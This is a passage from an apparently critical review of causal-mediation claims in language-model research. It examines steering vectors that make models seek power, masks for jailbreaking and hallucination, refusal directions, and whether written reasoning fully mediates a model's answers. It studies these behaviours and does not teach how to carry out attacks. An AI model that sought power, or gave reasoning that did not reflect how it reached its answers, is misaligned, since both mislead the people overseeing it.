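The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from the behaviour of the steered models. Another language model scored their answers from 1 to 4 for power-seeking. At the strongest setting, the full vector produced an average score of 2.94 and the masked vectors produced 2.86 or 2.87. Doan and colleagues describe this as keeping 97 to 98 percent of the effectiveness, but this ratio of raw scores overstates how much of the effect remained, because an unsteered model doesn't score zero. The full vector produced a score of 1.79 when they subtracted it at normal strength and 2.16 when they added it, so the unsteered score is probably between the two. Measured from there, the masked vectors kept about 90 to 94 percent of the change.

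The masks also kept more dimensions than the paper's summary suggests. The summary's figures of 10 to 30 percent were training targets. In a comparison of training methods, the masks for power-seeking kept 32 to 34 percent of the dimensions whatever the target, and the masks for hallucination and jailbreaking kept 43 to 45 percent.

### Where the added vector goes

To show that the mask had found the mediating dimensions, Doan and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B at layer 15 and measured how the activations changed at layer 16. The mask for this test contained 1,092 of the 4,096 dimensions, or 26.7 percent. Those dimensions accounted for 94.3 percent of the change, compared with 51.2 percent for a random set of the same size.

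The skip connection would produce a result like this even if the mask had nothing to do with power-seeking. The masked vector is zero outside the mask, so all of the change is inside the mask when steering is applied. The skip connection then carries the vector forward in the same dimensions, and layer 16 adds its own output. If an experimenter added 1 to a dimension that no later layer reads, that dimension would still hold all of the change one layer later, yet the model's answers would stay the same. The 94.3 percent therefore shows mainly that one layer doesn't alter the stream very much.

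The figure also depends on how one measures change. Doan and colleagues report that a random 26.7 percent of the dimensions holds 51.2 percent of the change. Such a set should hold about 26.7 percent of the total change but about √0.267, or 52 percent, of the length of the vector of changes, so the published shares are probably ratios of lengths. The paper also reports an average absolute change per dimension of 0.0381 inside the mask and 0.0174 overall. From these averages, the mask holds 0.267 × 0.0381 / 0.0174, or about 58 percent, of the total absolute change.

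A better test would be to train a second vector in the same way, but confine it to the 73 percent of dimensions that the mask leaves out, and steer the model with it. If this vector changed the model's behaviour about as much as the first, the dimensions that the mask keeps would be one of several sets that can produce power-seeking, like the three heads that could each give the right answer alone. If it had little effect, the hypothesis would be much more plausible.

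Even then, the result would apply to steering, not to what happens when a prompt makes the model seek power. Steering adds the same vector to every prompt, while a mediator has to transmit the effect of changing the prompt. A test of complete mediation would patch the masked dimensions from a prompt that elicits power-seeking into a matched prompt that doesn't.

Doan and colleagues say that their method works as described only if the learned mask recovers the true mediating dimensions and the front-door conditions hold, and they call those conditions approximate. They also note that they tested only models of about 7 billion parameters, on prompts similar to the training prompts, with language models as judges. Their abstract names a causal strategy, which none of the ten abstracts in Lin and Liu's audit did. Disclosing the positivity claim did not prevent the mistake in it, but readers could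 not have checked the claim otherwise, which is a good argument for disclosure.

### Many vectors, one behaviour

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that we can't tell from successful steering which direction a model uses. A small steering vector v changes the logits by approximately Jv, where J is a matrix of gradients. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero vector v₀, then adding any multiple of v₀ to v gives the same approximate change, so infinitely many vectors steer as well as v.

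Venkatesh and Kurapath list their three assumptions and point out that the proof depends on the linear approximation. They define two vectors as equivalent if both give the same outputs on every prompt. This leaves a further gap, because J changes from prompt to prompt, and a direction with no effect on one prompt may matter on another.

In their main experiment, Venkatesh and Kurapath took steering vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness, and added random vectors at right angles to them. The outputs hardly changed. The average difference was 0.12 standard deviations in a Llama model and 0.13 in a Qwen model, below the 0.2 limit they had set for a negligible difference. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the original vector is still there and a random direction rarely does much. In a further test with 50 random directions per trait, three of the ten averages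 were above the limit, although Venkatesh and Kurapath still count them as small.

They also compared vectors from two extraction methods. For sentiment in the Llama model, the vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.54, yet the outputs differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. The two directions may have the same effect, or neither vector may have changed the sentiment much at that strength. Comparing the two steered outputs with each other can't rule out the second explanation.

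In 2024, Arditi and others attributed models' refusals to a single direction, but *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found several directions that influence refusal independently. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found that their directions typically had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6, although the categories shared a common core. Steering along the different directions produced a similar trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much, so steering alone would not have revealed the difference. The original direction still affects refusal but doesn't fully mediate it.

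### Borrowing the front-door criterion

Other papers start from the front-door criterion but don't use its formula. *Look Within, Why LLMs Hallucinate* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2024) draws a graph in which a model's internal factors produce "hallucinated contents", which in turn produce false statements in the text. It assumes that the internal factors can affect the false statements only through the hallucinated contents, which is close to true by definition. The paper then makes a more substantive assumption by identifying the hallucinated contents with particular attention layers, even though information can bypass any attention layer through the skip connection.

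They also misstate the front-door criterion by requiring X and Y to be independent once M is known. The method allows a hidden variable to affect both X and Y, in which case X and Y remain associated even when M is known.

Their experiment zeroed one attention layer at a time and measured accuracy on questions that tend to elicit false answers. Removing layer 3 of a Llama 2 model raised accuracy by about 2 points on one benchmark, and removing layer 13 of a small Gemma model raised it by about 4 points on another. Removing certain middle layers lowered accuracy a lot. These ordinary ablation results neither use nor test the graph. Each gain was also the largest among the roughly nine layers tried in that model, so some of it may be luck.

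*Causal Front-Door Adjustment for Robust Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* (2026) treats safety training as a hidden confounder and posits that the task's meaning is a complete, unconfounded mediator.

### Written reasoning as the mediator

Several prompting papers use the reasoning that a model writes before its answer as the mediator, which anyone can read. In *Causal Prompting*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the influence of biases that a model picked up in training. In their graph, the prompt X leads to the written reasoning R, which leads to the answer A, and a hidden variable U, representing the biases, affects both X and A. They acknowledge that U might also affect R but leave out that arrow "to simplify", so that the graph meets the front-door criterion.

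The assumption that nothing hidden affects both the reasoning and the answer holds once the full prompt is given, because a model samples its reasoning one token at a time and the random draws don't depend on anything else. Sampling also provides variation that activations lack, since the same prompt can lead to different reasoning.

Complete mediation is much harder to defend, because the model can still read the question while it writes the answer. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that answers don't always follow from the written reasoning. They say models may follow implicit reasoning instead, and they include it in U. But the question causes the model's implicit reasoning about it, so the arrow should run from X to U rather than from U to X. This makes U a second mediator that bypasses R.

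The front-door formula could still be useful here, because it can estimate the effect through the mediator even when there is a bypass. Applied to written reasoning, it would give the answer that the reasoning supports when the influence of the particular question is averaged out, which may be close to what Zhang and colleagues want. Computing this would require attaching the same reasoning to many different prompts, but Zhang and colleagues vary only the worked examples in the prompt. They keep the question fixed because changing it would change its meaning.

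Later papers criticise the simplification but introduce a new problem. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models*, point out that background passages supplied with a question can affect both the question and the reasoning. They therefore condition on these passages, which relaxes the assumption about confounding but still requires the reasoning to be a complete mediator. They then drop the sum over queries, arguing that the query is fixed. *Causal Prompting for Implicit Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models* (2025) likewise holds that the standard criterion doesn't apply because nobody can manipulate the query. But anyone can manipulate the query by typing a different one.

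Dropping that sum removes the adjustment for the hidden variable. For a question q without background passages, the formula becomes

Σᵣ P(r | q) P(a | r, q) = P(a | q)

This is just the probability that the model gives answer a to question q. Suppose the model produces one line of reasoning 60 percent of the time, after which it answers "Marie" with probability 0.9, and another 40 percent of the time, after which that probability is 0.2. The formula gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, which is how often the model would say "Marie" anyway. With background passages e, the result is Σₑ P(a | q, e) P(e), which adjusts for the passages but not for U and no longer includes the written reasoning.

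Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for an actress's middle name. Three of five samples gave the wrong answer, "Jaret", and two gave the right one, "Marie", which their method chose. For the original passage, the exact formula would have kept the majority answer, "Jaret", so the correction must have come from how they estimated the formula's terms, which involved altered versions of the passage.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought*, accept that the earlier assumptions may not hold for every task. They use a classifier to sort questions into types, then apply the standard formula to arithmetic and the version with background knowledge to questions that need outside information. The classifier comes from earlier work on prompting styles, where it chose how the model should write its reasoning, and it uses no information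 about which causal graph is correct.

The choice of graph doesn't affect how the final calculation ranks the answers. The method groups sampled pieces of reasoning by similarity, weights each group by its share of the samples, and multiplies that weight by how often each answer follows. The term for background knowledge is the same for every answer, so it can't change which one wins this weighted vote.

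The vote seems to work fairly well. On a set of school maths problems, a Llama model scored 79.7 percent with the vote and 69.7 percent with Zhang and colleagues' method, but GPT-3.5 did better with the older method, scoring 84.2 percent against 81.5. Leaving out the weights lowered the GPT-3.5 result by about 3 points. However, a voting method can improve accuracy even if the reasoning is not a complete mediator.

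Li, Xu and colleagues also defend their use of a single hidden confounder. They found that models often reasoned correctly and then went wrong at the last step, and they take this as a sign of one dominant confounder. Zhang and colleagues report the same pattern. The pattern is better evidence of a bypass, because if the answer depended only on the written reasoning, correct reasoning should lead to the right answer about equally often whatever the question was.

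A researcher could directly test whether the question affects a model's answer only through its written reasoning, even without access to the model's activations. She would take two versions of a maths problem that differ in one number, collect the model's reasoning for each, and paste the reasoning for one version under the other. If the reasoning is a complete mediator, the final answer should match the pasted reasoning as often as it does under the original question. Any shift towards the answer to the question shown would measure how much the question affects the answer without going through the reasoning.
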